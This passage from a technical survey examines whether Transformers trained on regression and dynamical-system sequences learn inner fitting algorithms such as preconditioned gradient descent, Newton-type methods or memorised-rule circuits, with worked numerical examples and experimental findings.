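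Still, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In the original version, a separate linear model learned much better from one gradient step on the decoded vectors than from one on the raw inputs. This shows that a gradient step could use the decoded information. To show that the Transformer does use it, one would have to change the preconditioned input inside the network and check that the prediction changes as the theory requires.

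Von Oswald acknowledged these limits in the talk. He said the team could analyse the single linear layer thoroughly but had to "fall back to linear probes" for deeper networks, and he called the figure on the slide "a cherry picked result". The published probe results, however, average over five training runs, so they do not depend on one favourable network.

### Linear replacements and the contrast with induction heads

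The theory applies to the softmax networks only if their layers behave roughly linearly. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. They recorded the inputs and outputs of each softmax layer, trained a linear attention layer to reproduce the outputs, and substituted it for the original. Replacing a layer after the first this way reduced accuracy only slightly. The first layer is an exception, as the theory predicts, because it has to copy from one exact position.

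This test changes the running network, so it avoids the main weakness of the probes. It shows that little of what the later layers do depends on the sharp selectivity of the softmax. In one two-layer network with a single head per layer, the distilled weights had much the same structure as the originals. However, the researchers replaced layers one at a time and trained the replacements on the same kind of data, so the result doesn't show that a wholly linear network would work as well. It also doesn't show that the linear computation is gradient descent.

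Distinguishing the proposed learner from an induction head is useful. Vectors almost never repeat exactly, so the natural version of an induction head for them is kernel regression. It averages the states that followed earlier ones, giving more weight where the earlier state was similar to the current one. A softmax attention layer can do this directly.

Take a two-dimensional sequence that turns by 90° at each step: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0). The next element is (0, −1). Least squares finds it exactly, because the current state is −1 times the first, so its successor must be −1 times the second. Kernel regression compares the current state with the first two and obtains scores of −1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and the prediction is

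0.27 × (0, 1) + 0.73 × (−1, 0) = (−0.73, 0.27)

No weighted average with positive weights could give the right answer, because every such average lies on the line segment between (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

With enough data, some earlier state will be close to the current one and kernel regression's average becomes accurate, but the amount of data needed grows very quickly with the dimension. The researchers compared kernel regression with regularised least squares in 4 to 60 dimensions, with contexts four times as long as the dimension, and kernel regression fell behind as the dimension grew. Among 16 random directions in four dimensions, the one nearest to a given direction is typically about 35° away. Among 240 random directions in 60 dimensions, it is about 70° away, so even the best match is only weakly related to the current state. Least squares needs only enough independent pairs to cover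 the dimensions.

A Transformer that still predicts well in many dimensions must therefore do more than look up similar states. Good predictions in two or three dimensions are weak evidence of a fitting procedure, because lookup would also work there.

### Seven layers compared with seven steps

Von Oswald and colleagues also built the proposed algorithm directly. It takes six preconditioning steps and then one gradient step, on tokens that already contain the right pairs. They tuned its settings to predict the sequences as well as possible, not to imitate the Transformer. They then compared its error at each context length with that of a seven-layer softmax network.

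The curves were very similar for the partly observed task and almost identical for the nonlinear one. The match is more convincing because the researchers didn't fit the algorithm to the network. However, the number of layers doesn't quite match the number of steps. If the network's first layer only binds tokens, six layers remain for an algorithm that takes seven steps. The first layer may do more than bind, or the later layers may be more efficient than the hand-built steps.

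A more basic problem is that good algorithms for this task tend to have similar error curves. Without noise, least squares is the best possible predictor for random orthogonal matrices. Earlier pairs determine how the matrix acts on the part of the current state that lies in directions the network has already seen. The remaining part is as likely to map to one vector as to its negative, so the best guess for the result is zero, and the smallest least-squares solution also predicts zero. Any network that trains well will therefore approach the least-squares error curve, whatever it does internally.

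An average error can also hide disagreements on individual sequences. The 2022 paper on regression prompts therefore also compared individual predictions and how they changed with small changes in the input. Von Oswald and colleagues found close agreement but warned that "the underlying algorithms could still be different" and went on to compare weights. The weights of the seven-layer softmax networks could not be compared as cleanly, because the input layer can represent the data in many equivalent ways. Other second-order methods therefore remain candidates for the algorithm these networks implement.

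### Few-shot regression and the early rise in error

If a network trained on sequences has a general fitting procedure, it should solve regression problems without further training. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained networks prompts of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, where the inputs are independent random vectors and y = W*x. Unlike the training sequences, these prompts do not form a single trajectory, because each new input is unrelated to the previous target.

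The networks still learned from the examples, but their error rose before it fell. According to the theory, this happens because a network that binds neighbouring tokens forms not only the correct pairs x₁ → y₁ and x₂ → y₂ but also the spurious pair y₁ → x₂, so nearly half of its training pairs are wrong.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can make an early prediction worse than no prediction. Let the rule be y = −x and the prompt be 1, −1, −3, so that the correct answer is 3. The neighbouring pairs are 1 → −1 and −1 → −3, and least squares finds the multiplier

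(1 × (−1) + (−1) × (−3)) / (1² + (−1)²) = 1

It predicts −3. The squared error is 36, whereas predicting zero would have given 9.

In more dimensions, the wrong pairs act as noise. Least squares with little or no penalty is most sensitive to noise when the number of pairs is close to the number of dimensions, because it can then fit the noise exactly. With ten dimensions, that happens after about five examples.

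Later, the wrong pairs partly cancel because their inputs and targets are unrelated, but they still shrink the fitted matrix towards zero. With N examples, the correct pairs contribute about NW* to the sum of target-input products and the wrong pairs contribute about zero, while both add to the sum of squared inputs. The fitted matrix therefore approaches NW*/(2N), half the correct one. Even with unlimited examples, least squares on the mixed pairs still has a quarter of the squared error of always predicting zero.

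The researchers ran least squares on exactly this mixed set of pairs and found the same early rise followed by a similar decline. This is some of the best behavioural evidence in the study, because the theory predicts a specific mistake that a learner would have avoided if it recognised the alternation of inputs and targets. But the mistake mainly confirms how the network builds its training pairs, since kernel regression on the same pairs would also be less accurate because of the spurious ones.

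The researchers reduced the damage without changing the network's weights. They trained one extra token to insert after each example, which improved predictions considerably. Adding a trained sequence of 20 tokens at the start of the prompt further improved predictions for the first few examples. When they inserted the extra token after each of the first 20 examples and then stopped, the error gradually returned to its usual level.

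The researchers also gave the networks two regression tasks in succession. The error on the second task fell as its examples accumulated, so the networks could replace what they had learned from the first. Plain least squares weights old and new examples equally, so it can only dilute the old rule gradually. The rule never changed within a training sequence, so the training loss had not determined how quickly the networks should forget.

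### Building least squares into a layer

If attention layers spend their depth approximating least squares, one layer that solves the problem exactly should be able to replace several of them. Von Oswald and colleagues designed the mesa-layer to do this. At each position t, it treats the keys as inputs and the values as targets, and finds the matrix

Φₜ = argmin over Φ of ½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ), with i running from 1 to t

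At the minimum, the slope with respect to Φ is zero:

Φₜ(Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + I/λ) = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket, written Rₜ, gives

Φₜ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)Rₜ

The layer then outputs Φₜqₜ, where qₜ is the current query. Without Rₜ, this would be ordinary linear attention. Rₜ corrects for how often and how strongly the keys have pointed in each direction.

Each token adds only one product kₜkₜᵀ to the bracket, so the layer can update the previous inverse with the Sherman–Morrison formula:

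Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ − (Rₜ₋₁kₜkₜᵀRₜ₋₁) / (1 + kₜᵀRₜ₋₁kₜ), starting from R₀ = λI

When keys and values are single numbers and λ = 1, the keys 1 and 2 reduce R from 1 to 1/2 and then to 1/6. If the values are 2 and 5, the sum of value-key products is 12, so the fitted multiplier is 12/6 = 2. For a query of 3, the mesa-layer outputs 6, while linear attention outputs 12 × 3 = 36. A weaker penalty would bring the multiplier closer to the ordinary least-squares answer of 2.4.

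Like linear attention, the layer needs only a fixed amount of memory. Its main drawback is that training cannot process all positions in parallel, because each inverse depends on the previous one. The researchers also describe a parallel version that approximates the inverse with a Neumann series, as in their two-stage construction.

On linear sequences with prepared tokens, one mesa-layer slightly outperformed six layers of linear attention. With raw tokens, a network with one softmax layer for binding and one mesa-layer slightly outperformed seven softmax layers.

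These results show that least squares is useful for this task and that ordinary Transformers need several layers to approach it, but they are only indirect evidence of what ordinary Transformers compute. The researchers chose data for which least squares is an excellent method, so a layer with a built-in solver should do well even if no other network learned to optimise. This caution applies even more to text, and the paper accepts that good results for language models with mesa-layers cannot establish mesa-optimisation in standard ones.

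### How many learners these networks contain

The simplest account of the findings is that each network contains one learner, spread over many components. In the six-layer linear networks, 24 heads contribute to one prediction. The preconditioning and the gradient steps use the same pairs and reduce the same error, so they are parts of one fit rather than two learners.

Even the one-layer network can be described in more than one way, however. If its gradient step, of size η, starts from the rule "multiply the current element by α", the one-step prediction becomes

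αsₜ + η Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁(sᵢ · sₜ) − ηα Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ · sₜ)

The first term alone gives a scaled copy of the current element, and the second is a gradient step from zero. In the original version of the paper, von Oswald and colleagues speculated that the layer combines gradient descent with separate averaging of recent elements, which would be a small mixture with constant weights. The last term could help decide between the descriptions, because a plain sum of a copying rule and an independent gradient step would not contain it.

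The balance between the terms depends on the data. A layer trained on sequences that shrink over time greatly outperformed a gradient step from zero. Its weights still contained the gradient term, but other terms were about as large. Repeating a scaled copy of the current element is a good guess when all the sequences are shrinking, but it doesn't help when W* is equally likely to send the state in any direction.

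The study could not have found much evidence for selection or for a gate, because either would have been of little use on its training data. The researchers trained separate networks on the linear, partly observed and nonlinear tasks, so each network's sequences came from one family and one fitting procedure was enough for all of them. A network trained on all three families would have to determine from the context how many earlier elements to bind and whether to transform them before fitting. It might then develop several learners, or one flexible learner that handles every case. Von Oswald and colleagues left this question open and hoped that others would study the emergence of "single, multiple or mixture of expert models" in trained Transformers.

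## Tests on unfamiliar inputs: which algorithm did the model learn?

On prompts like those in its training data, a Transformer's predictions can closely match those of several algorithms at once. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), a model trained on noiseless 20-dimensional regression had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero scores about 1. Least squares reaches zero error after 20 examples, but so would any method that approximates it well. Researchers tell the algorithms apart by measuring how quickly the predictions improve from layer to layer, or by changing the data so that the algorithms give different predictions.

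### Gradient descent and Newton's method on an ill-conditioned problem

Take the pairs (10, 0) → 10 and (0, 1) → 1. The rule y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits both exactly when each weight is 1. The squared error is

L = ½[(10 − 10w₁)² + (1 − w₂)²]

Its curvature (second derivative) is 100 in the direction of w₁ and 1 in the direction of w₂. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, and a problem with a large condition number is ill-conditioned.

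Gradient descent must use one step size for both weights, and any step above 0.02 makes w₁ diverge. With a step of 0.01, the first update sets w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0.01. Each later update removes 1% of the remaining error in w₂, so it takes 459 updates in total to bring that error below 1%.

Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of curvatures. Here, that means dividing the first slope by 100 and the second by 1, which gives the right answer in a single step. The difficulty is finding the inverse. Iterative Newton, also called the Newton–Schulz method, approximates it with multiplications and subtractions alone. If S is the matrix of curvatures and M is the current estimate of its inverse, each iteration computes

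M ← 2M − MSM

In a direction with curvature s and estimate m, the remaining error is 1 − sm, and each iteration squares it. Starting from 0.01 times the identity matrix, the error in w₂ falls as follows:

| Updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.851 |
| 8 | 0.923 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.00003 |

From this start, k iterations of Newton give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps from zero, for any data. The two methods therefore pass through many of the same predictions but differ in how much progress they make per update. The number of gradient steps needed grows in proportion to the condition number, while the number of Newton iterations grows with its logarithm.

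### Convergence from layer to layer

Deqing Fu and colleagues used this difference in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, first posted in October 2023. They trained a 12-layer softmax model on 20-dimensional regression with up to 40 examples. To get a prediction from every layer, they froze the model and fitted a new output layer to each layer's activations. For each layer, they then found how many steps of each algorithm gave errors that best matched the layer's errors.

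Between the third and ninth layers, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps that matched a given layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

In another experiment, the inputs had a variance of 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. The researchers drew new directions for every prompt, so no fixed rescaling stored in the weights could solve the problem. The model still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on well-conditioned data. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to match the model, so a 12-layer network that took one plain gradient step per layer could not have done this.

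The evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. The similarity between the model's errors and Newton's was 0.991, where 1 is perfect agreement, but gradient descent also scored 0.957 when its number of steps wasn't limited. BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, matched the model's layer-by-layer progress as Newton's method did. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. The trained layers each correspond to three Newton iterations, so they also can't be copies of the paper's own construction, which performs one per layer. The refitted output layers are only probes, so they don't show what the next layer uses.

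The dispute between gradient descent and Newton's method soon became narrower. In February 2024, Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues had matched to trained linear networks, can converge at a second-order rate. Its preconditioning step changes a curvature s to

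s(1 − γs)²

With γ = 0.005, the curvatures 100 and 1 become 25 and 0.99. If the next two layers use γ = 0.02 and γ = 0.08, the condition number falls from 25 to 6.6 and then to 1.9. A few ordinary gradient steps can then finish the optimisation. So "gradient descent with preconditioning at every layer" and "a second-order method" can describe the same network. A later revision of Fu and colleagues' paper cites the result to support its own claim.

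A month later, *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared linear-attention networks with second- and third-order Newton iterations. The second-order version squares the remaining error at each iteration, and the third-order version cubes it. The researchers trained networks with one to six layers on 10-dimensional regression with 50 examples. They then varied one coordinate of the test input and plotted the predictions. Within the familiar range, the networks' predictions fell between those of the two Newton versions.

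Linear attention multiplies three quantities that all depend on the data, so each layer can roughly triple the highest power of the data matrix in the result. Two layers can reach the ninth power, while two second-order iterations reach only the seventh and two third-order iterations reach the seventeenth. This comparison limits what the networks could compute, but it doesn't identify the algorithm they learned, because many formulas use the same powers.

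When the test coordinate left the familiar range, the predictions no longer followed the straight line that any linear rule would produce. Layer normalisation improved the predictions on familiar inputs but added spikes outside that range. Part of the failure may come from the attention pattern. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that a linear Transformer's output is always linear in the test input if no token can attend to that input. In Giannou and colleagues' networks, tokens could attend to the test input, so an extreme value could also distort the fit to the examples.

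Giannou and colleagues also constructed a Transformer that performs Newton's method for logistic regression, using at least 11 layers per step. Trained networks approached Newton's solution with fewer layers than this, so they probably used a method that needs fewer layers. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes a first-order method for the same task.

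### Prompts with different noise levels

Varying the noise also helps tell algorithms apart, because the best prediction depends on the noise level. With standard Gaussian coefficients, the best ridge penalty is the noise variance, σ², so a learner with one fixed penalty cannot be optimal for every prompt when the noise differs between prompts.

Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear Transformers on such prompts, with 10-dimensional inputs and 20 examples. GD++ behaved much like ridge regression with a single penalty for all prompts. Less restricted networks adapted to the noise, even with only one head and four adjustable numbers per layer. When the noise level varied widely, four layers were enough to beat a version of ridge regression that estimates the noise from its own errors. Networks with five or more layers matched or beat another version with two extra settings tuned to the data.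 An iterative version of the adaptive ridge method that avoids matrix inversion needed about 100 steps to converge.

One of the mechanisms they identified rescales every target by

1 + ω Σᵢ yᵢ²

where ω is a trained number. Suppose σ is either 1 or 3. With 20 examples in 10 dimensions, the sum of squared targets averages 220 in the first case and 380 in the second, so it carries information about the noise. Ridge regression shrinks the least-squares weights to roughly 20/(20 + σ²) of their size, or 0.95 and 0.69. With ω = −0.00125, the layer multiplies the targets by about 0.73 and 0.53. These factors have the same ratio as 0.95 and 0.69, and increasing the step size by about 31% makes both correct. Another mechanism reduces the step size when the examples fit a line poorly, which has a similar effect to stopping the fit early.

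*Transformers as Statisticians* leaves open how trained models adapt to the noise. The smallest networks here have no room for separate estimators, so they must adapt by adjusting one fit. Behaviour that looks like selection among estimators can therefore come from one learner with adjustable settings, although larger softmax models may work differently. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that every layer of a linear Transformer of this kind maintains a linear model of the data, whatever its weights, so finding a linear fit does not in itself reveal anything about training.

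Among networks trained only on noise levels of 1 and 3, the more flexible ones, with full weight matrices, had lower error at these levels than those with diagonal matrices, but they did worse at levels not used in training.

### Failures outside the training distribution

In July 2025, Hill, Eyre and Creager challenged the inner-solver hypothesis most directly in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They divided a 20-dimensional space into two perpendicular 10-dimensional subspaces and trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on prompts of up to 40 noiseless examples, with inputs only from the first subspace. They then tested the model on inputs from the first subspace, the second or the whole space.

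Least squares works equally well in either half. The trained model did well in the familiar half and badly in the unfamiliar one, and its error rose gradually as the researchers mixed in more of the unfamiliar directions. Its errors also differed from those of least squares applied only to the familiar part of each input, so it wasn't simply ignoring the unfamiliar directions. A second experiment restricted the coefficients of the hidden rule instead of the inputs and gave nearly identical results.

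Even on familiar prompts, the error of least squares was several orders of magnitude lower than the model's once there were enough examples to determine the rule. This rules out an exact solver, but least squares is a strict standard here. Without noise, it is exact up to rounding, so even an approximate method with a tiny error will be orders of magnitude worse.

Hill and colleagues also looked for a sign of unfamiliar prompts in the activations just before the output. For each prompt, they put the activations at the input positions into a matrix and computed its singular vectors, the perpendicular directions that account for most of the activations' size. On familiar prompts, the first two directions were almost the same every time. The researchers called this a spectral signature and used it to mark out the region where 95% of familiar prompts should fall. About 94% of new prompts from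 the training half fell inside the region, but only 19% of those from the other half did. For a model trained on the whole space, the figures were 91% and 93%.

The two directions also matter for the output. In the restricted model, they accounted for 98.5% of the activations' size, and removing everything else changed the predictions by a mean squared error of 0.195, compared with a target variance of about 10. Across prompts from both halves, a stronger signature went with a lower loss (correlation −0.557). That accounts for about 31% of the variation in loss, and some of it must reflect the overall gap between the two groups. The signature is useful for detecting unfamiliar prompts, but it is weak evidence about which algorithm the model learned. The last layer only has to produce one number, so its activations could be nearly two-dimensional after almost any computation.

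Earlier in 2025, Liu, Grogan and colleagues had tested whether extra layers work like extra iterations in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. They trained models with up to 64 layers on problems with 20 equations and five unknowns. At first, each added layer reduced the error by more than a gradient step would, as Fu and colleagues had found. But the error levelled off near 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers, while gradient descent reached an error almost a million times lower.

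Their explanation is that softmax attention is bad at exact multiplication. They prove that a single softmax head in one layer cannot compute exact squares for all inputs, and an eight-layer Transformer trained only to multiply numbers still had an error of about 10⁻⁶. A network built from such parts might follow a sensible algorithm but do its arithmetic accurately only over the range it was trained on.

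Another test supports this explanation. When Liu and colleagues made the targets about ten times larger, the squared error of a 12-layer model grew by a factor of 10⁸. Least squares, gradient descent and Newton's method with preset steps are all linear in the targets, so their squared errors would have grown by a factor of about 100. The Transformer evidently approximated a linear method only near its training data.

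The researchers avoided much of the problem by changing both the architecture and the task. They trained three-layer networks made only of polynomial operations, including linear attention, to reproduce single gradient steps. When applied repeatedly, these networks reached errors near 10⁻¹³, and they lost 10,000 times less accuracy on unfamiliar problems than standard Transformers did. However, the researchers made gradient descent the training target, so these networks are not examples of an optimiser that emerged from prediction.

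### What a failure can rule out

A good reply to Hill and colleagues is that training rewards a learner for doing well on its training distribution, and the best learner for a narrow distribution may have to fail outside it. Suppose every training rule has the form y = wx₁, so the second input coordinate never matters. After one noiseless pair, (2, 1) → 6, a learner adapted to these rules infers w = 3. Ordinary least squares has to find two weights from the same pair, so it chooses the smallest weights that fit, (2.4, 1.2), and makes worse predictions for these rules.

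If the true rule is y = 5x₂, the specialised learner infers w = 2.5 from the pair (2, 1) → 5, then predicts 2.5 instead of 10 for the input (1, 2). More examples don't help, because it can't represent the second coordinate's effect. It still fits a parameter to the context, but within a smaller family of rules.

Hill and colleagues' own results fit this account. When they restricted the coefficients to 5, 10 or 15 dimensions, the model's error levelled off after about that many examples, whereas ordinary least squares needs 20. A model trained on noisy targets still behaved like ridge regression when tested on clean ones, because that method had suited its noisy training data.

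But the reply doesn't cover every failure. The table shows whether three standard learners would cope with each change, assuming noiseless data. The Bayesian learner assumes that the rule is linear and that its coefficients follow the training distribution.

| Change after training | Least squares | Gradient steps of fixed size | Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients in new directions | Yes | Yes | No |
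| Larger inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inputs in new directions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Larger targets, from larger coefficients | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trained Transformers failed in all four cases. Larger inputs cause problems for gradient descent because they increase the curvature. In the two-dimensional example, doubling the inputs raises the larger curvature to 400, and a step of 0.01 then triples the error in w₁ at every update. Hill and colleagues found that error grew rapidly with input size in a model trained at one scale, but much less in a model trained at three scales. Von Oswald and colleagues had already used such failures as a test in 2022. When they changed the range of the inputs or the size of the hidden rule, the loss of their trained linear networks followed that of gradient descent with the same preset steps, though less closely as depth increased. This match is better evidence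 of a shared algorithm than agreement on easy prompts.

Poor answers on inputs in new directions need another explanation. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, the training loss doesn't depend on how the network processes that direction. A sound fitting procedure could then fail because its inputs are scrambled. Hill and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish this from a procedure that itself works only on the familiar half. For larger targets, the most likely cause is the limited range of the arithmetic.

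Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested the reply more directly. They represented each 10-dimensional rule as a point on a sphere and trained models only on rules within a given angle of a fixed point. Models trained on angles below about 120 degrees specialised, beating least squares on short contexts but failing on rules outside the training region. Models trained on wider angles did about equally well on every rule, including those almost opposite the fixed point. With noisy targets, the change came at about 135 degrees.

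A Bayesian learner that assigned zero probability to rules outside the training region would have failed on them, so the models trained on wider regions had learned something more general than their data required. But the extrapolation is smaller than the angle suggests, because in 10 dimensions a region of 120 degrees already contains about 94% of the sphere. The training rules also involve every input direction, unlike those in Hill and colleagues' experiment. Both sets of results can therefore be right, because a model may generalise to new combinations of familiar directions and still fail on directions it never had to use in training.

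### Prompts that switch tasks

A prompt can also become unfamiliar partway through. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (April 2026) trained small Transformers on linear functions, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and quadratic functions, which use the squares of the inputs. No training prompt mixed the two. The researchers then tested the models on prompts with up to 20 examples of one kind followed by up to 20 of the other, and asked for a prediction on the second kind.

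Earlier examples still interfered with predictions after the switch. The more linear examples came first, the worse the quadratic predictions were, and each additional quadratic example helped less than the last. The same happened when quadratic examples came first.

The order of training mattered a lot. Models trained first on linear and then on quadratic functions recovered fastest when the prompt switched from linear to quadratic functions. They did much worse when it switched from quadratic to linear, so part of their apparent resilience was a bias towards the task they had learned last. Models trained on both types in random alternation recovered least, and those trained first on linear functions and then on both fell in between.

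A single ordinary least-squares fit would also produce interference. With both the inputs and their squares as features, it can represent either task. After 10 linear and 10 quadratic examples, the fit retains on average half of the old linear rule, and after 10 more quadratic examples it retains a third. A learner that selected between tasks could discard the early examples once it had detected the change. The results therefore give some reason to doubt clean selection, but a mixture with slowly changing weights could also produce them. Rød and colleagues left a comparison of their models with exact regression methods to future work.

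### The versions that survive

These tests contradict the claims that standard Transformers learn a general least-squares solver from regression prompts and that each layer of a deep softmax model takes one plain gradient step. The 2022 result for a single linear layer still holds because the layer's weights match the gradient step directly. The theorems about such layers also still hold.

A more limited hypothesis fits the evidence much better. Training produces a procedure that estimates new rules from the context and corrects for curvature, but its step sizes, penalties and assumptions about the rules are built into the weights, so it works on the kinds of input for which training has calibrated it. This procedure is still an inner learner, and it can count as a mesa-optimiser in von Oswald and colleagues' sense if it reduces an error on the context. For the dynamical-systems models, a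 close match with least squares on familiar sequences is therefore not evidence of a solver that would work on any sequence.

Transformers may also learn different procedures from one another, even when their average errors are similar. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) trained very small Transformers to output least-squares estimates. In some cases they relied mainly on layer normalisation, which can perform the division in the exact formula, though another mechanism improved the fit. The logistic-regression paper mentioned above cites a 2024 study of adversarial attacks, which are changes to a prompt chosen to cause errors. Attacks designed for one Transformer transferred poorly to classical algorithms and to Transformers trained from different random starting weights. In September 2026, *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) still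 listed both preconditioned gradient descent and Newton-type methods as accounts of in-context regression.

The network might instead have learned only a smooth map from contexts to predictions, with no fitting procedure inside. This would explain failures outside the training range, but it is harder to reconcile with Goddard and colleagues' models trained on a wider range of rules, which predicted well for rules far from any in their training data. Whether a model specialises or generalises in this way depends partly on task diversity, and in small models trained on Markov chains, circuits for the two solutions compete.

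## Competing circuits in models trained on Markov chains

A large enough network can store ten regression rules, but stored rules don't help when every prompt follows a new one. Between these extremes, the network can reduce the training loss either by storing rules or by inferring the rule from each prompt. Experiments with a limited number of tasks show how training settles on one of these solutions.

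### From stored rules to ridge regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew M linear rules, each with eight coefficients, from a Gaussian distribution before training. M measures task diversity. Every training prompt used one of these rules with new inputs and noise, and had up to 16 examples.

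The researchers compared the trained Transformer with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor averages the stored rules,

ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / (2σ²))

so a rule counts for more when it fits the examples better (σ² is the variance of the noise). No predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks. The generalising predictor is ridge regression with a penalty of σ², which is optimal for new rules from the same Gaussian.

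With up to about 64 tasks, an eight-layer Transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new rules. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the memorising predictor on new rules.

If these models failed to memorise only because they had not trained for long enough, more training data from the same tasks should push every model towards the memorising predictor. When Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task, this happened only below a threshold, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above it, extra training brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. A smaller, four-layer model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, which did not change when training ran four times as long.

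The model was also not simply storing the rules imprecisely. The Transformer still beat the memorising predictor after the researchers blurred each of the predictor's stored rules into a small Gaussian cloud, using the width that worked best on new rules.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 coefficients to 2¹⁶ for 32. Covering the space of possible rules would take exponentially more tasks, so the models did not generalise merely by storing a rule close to every new one. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Making the small model wider or deeper raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can store more rules.

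### Four strategies for a Markov chain

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied the question with plain sequences instead of regression prompts. They trained two-layer Transformers on sequences of 512 states, each generated by one Markov chain from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048. A chain with ten states has a 10 × 10 transition matrix, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current one.

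The models' predictions moved among four strategies, which Gibson and colleagues, who studied the same task, call 1-Gen, 2-Gen, 1-Mem and 2-Mem. The "1" strategies use only how often each state occurs, while the "2" strategies use which state follows which. The "Gen" (generalising) strategies estimate probabilities directly from the context, while the "Mem" (memorising) strategies use the context to recognise a stored chain.

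Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two stored chains. One is sticky and changes state with probability 0.1, while the other is restless and changes with probability 0.7. The context is A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The strategies give different probabilities that the next state is B:

| Strategy | Method | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Predict each state in proportion to its frequency | (3 + 1) / (7 + 2) = 0.44 |
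| 1-Mem | Weight stored chains by how well they explain the state frequencies | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.40 |
| 2-Gen | Count what has followed A so far | (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.80 |
| 2-Mem | Weight stored chains by how well they explain the transitions | 0.70 |

The added ones and twos keep the estimates away from 0 and 1 when the context is short. Both chains spend half their time in each state, so 1-Mem cannot distinguish them, but 2-Mem can because six changes in a row are over 100,000 times more likely under the restless chain. If the sequence came from a new chain that always changes state, 2-Gen would approach the correct answer of 1 as the context grew, while 2-Mem would stay at 0.70.

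Park and colleagues used two tests to distinguish the strategies. They shuffled the context, which preserves the frequency of each state but destroys the order, so it should harm only strategies that use pairs of consecutive states. They also gave the model sequences from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random ones, as memorisation would imply. They used the results to divide the training runs into four regions according to the number of chains and the length of training.

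They then described each model's predictions as a weighted sum of the four strategies. The weights were non-negative, added up to one and minimised the average squared difference from the model's probabilities. The fit was almost perfect in every setting. With 64 chains, most of the weight moved from 1-Gen to 2-Gen and then, after about 1,000 training steps, slowly to 2-Mem. Performance on new chains therefore improved and later got worse, while performance on the training chains kept improving. This fading of in-context learning is called transience.

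The researchers fitted the weights only on sequences from training chains, but the same weights also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall. This prediction is better evidence than the fit, because the strategies differ much more on new chains. However, it concerns only the model's outputs, and because the researchers used one set of weights for all contexts at a given stage of training, it cannot show whether the balance between strategies changes from prompt to prompt.

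Design choices also affected which strategy dominated. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before 2-Gen appeared. With only two states, 2-Gen almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains, because such small matrices are easy to store. When each token encoded a whole transition instead of a single state, 1-Mem disappeared, since counting pairs was then as easy as counting states.

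### Tracing the four circuits

Gibson and colleagues looked for the mechanisms that implement these strategies. Their Transformer has two layers, each with a single attention head and an MLP block, and represents each state with a vector of 64 numbers. They drew the transition probabilities of K ten-state chains at random, fixed them, and trained the model on sequences of length 256 from these chains.

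Almost every model began with 1-Gen. Models trained on few chains then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem, while those trained on many switched abruptly to 2-Gen. Models trained on an intermediate number moved to 2-Gen and later to 2-Mem. Memorisation has a lasting advantage on the training chains because recognising a chain takes less evidence than estimating it. With 128 chains, an ideal 2-Mem predictor nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to perform comparably.

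To trace a circuit, the researchers treated the network as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, MLP blocks and output. Each edge carries one component's contribution to the input of another. Separating the queries, keys and values of the attention heads gives 23 edges. The researchers cut one edge at a time by replacing its vector with the average over 512 sequences, then measured how much the predictions changed. Edges with a normalised effect above 0.25 formed a draft circuit. They then cut all the other edges at once and checked whether adding or removing any edge made much difference. This check led to small corrections in three of the four circuits.

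The 1-Gen circuit uses only the first layer. Its attention head averages over the whole sequence, which gives the frequency of each state, and the MLP block turns these frequencies into a prediction. The 1-Mem circuit starts with the same average but combines it with the current state. Both MLP blocks then help retrieve the matching transition probabilities.

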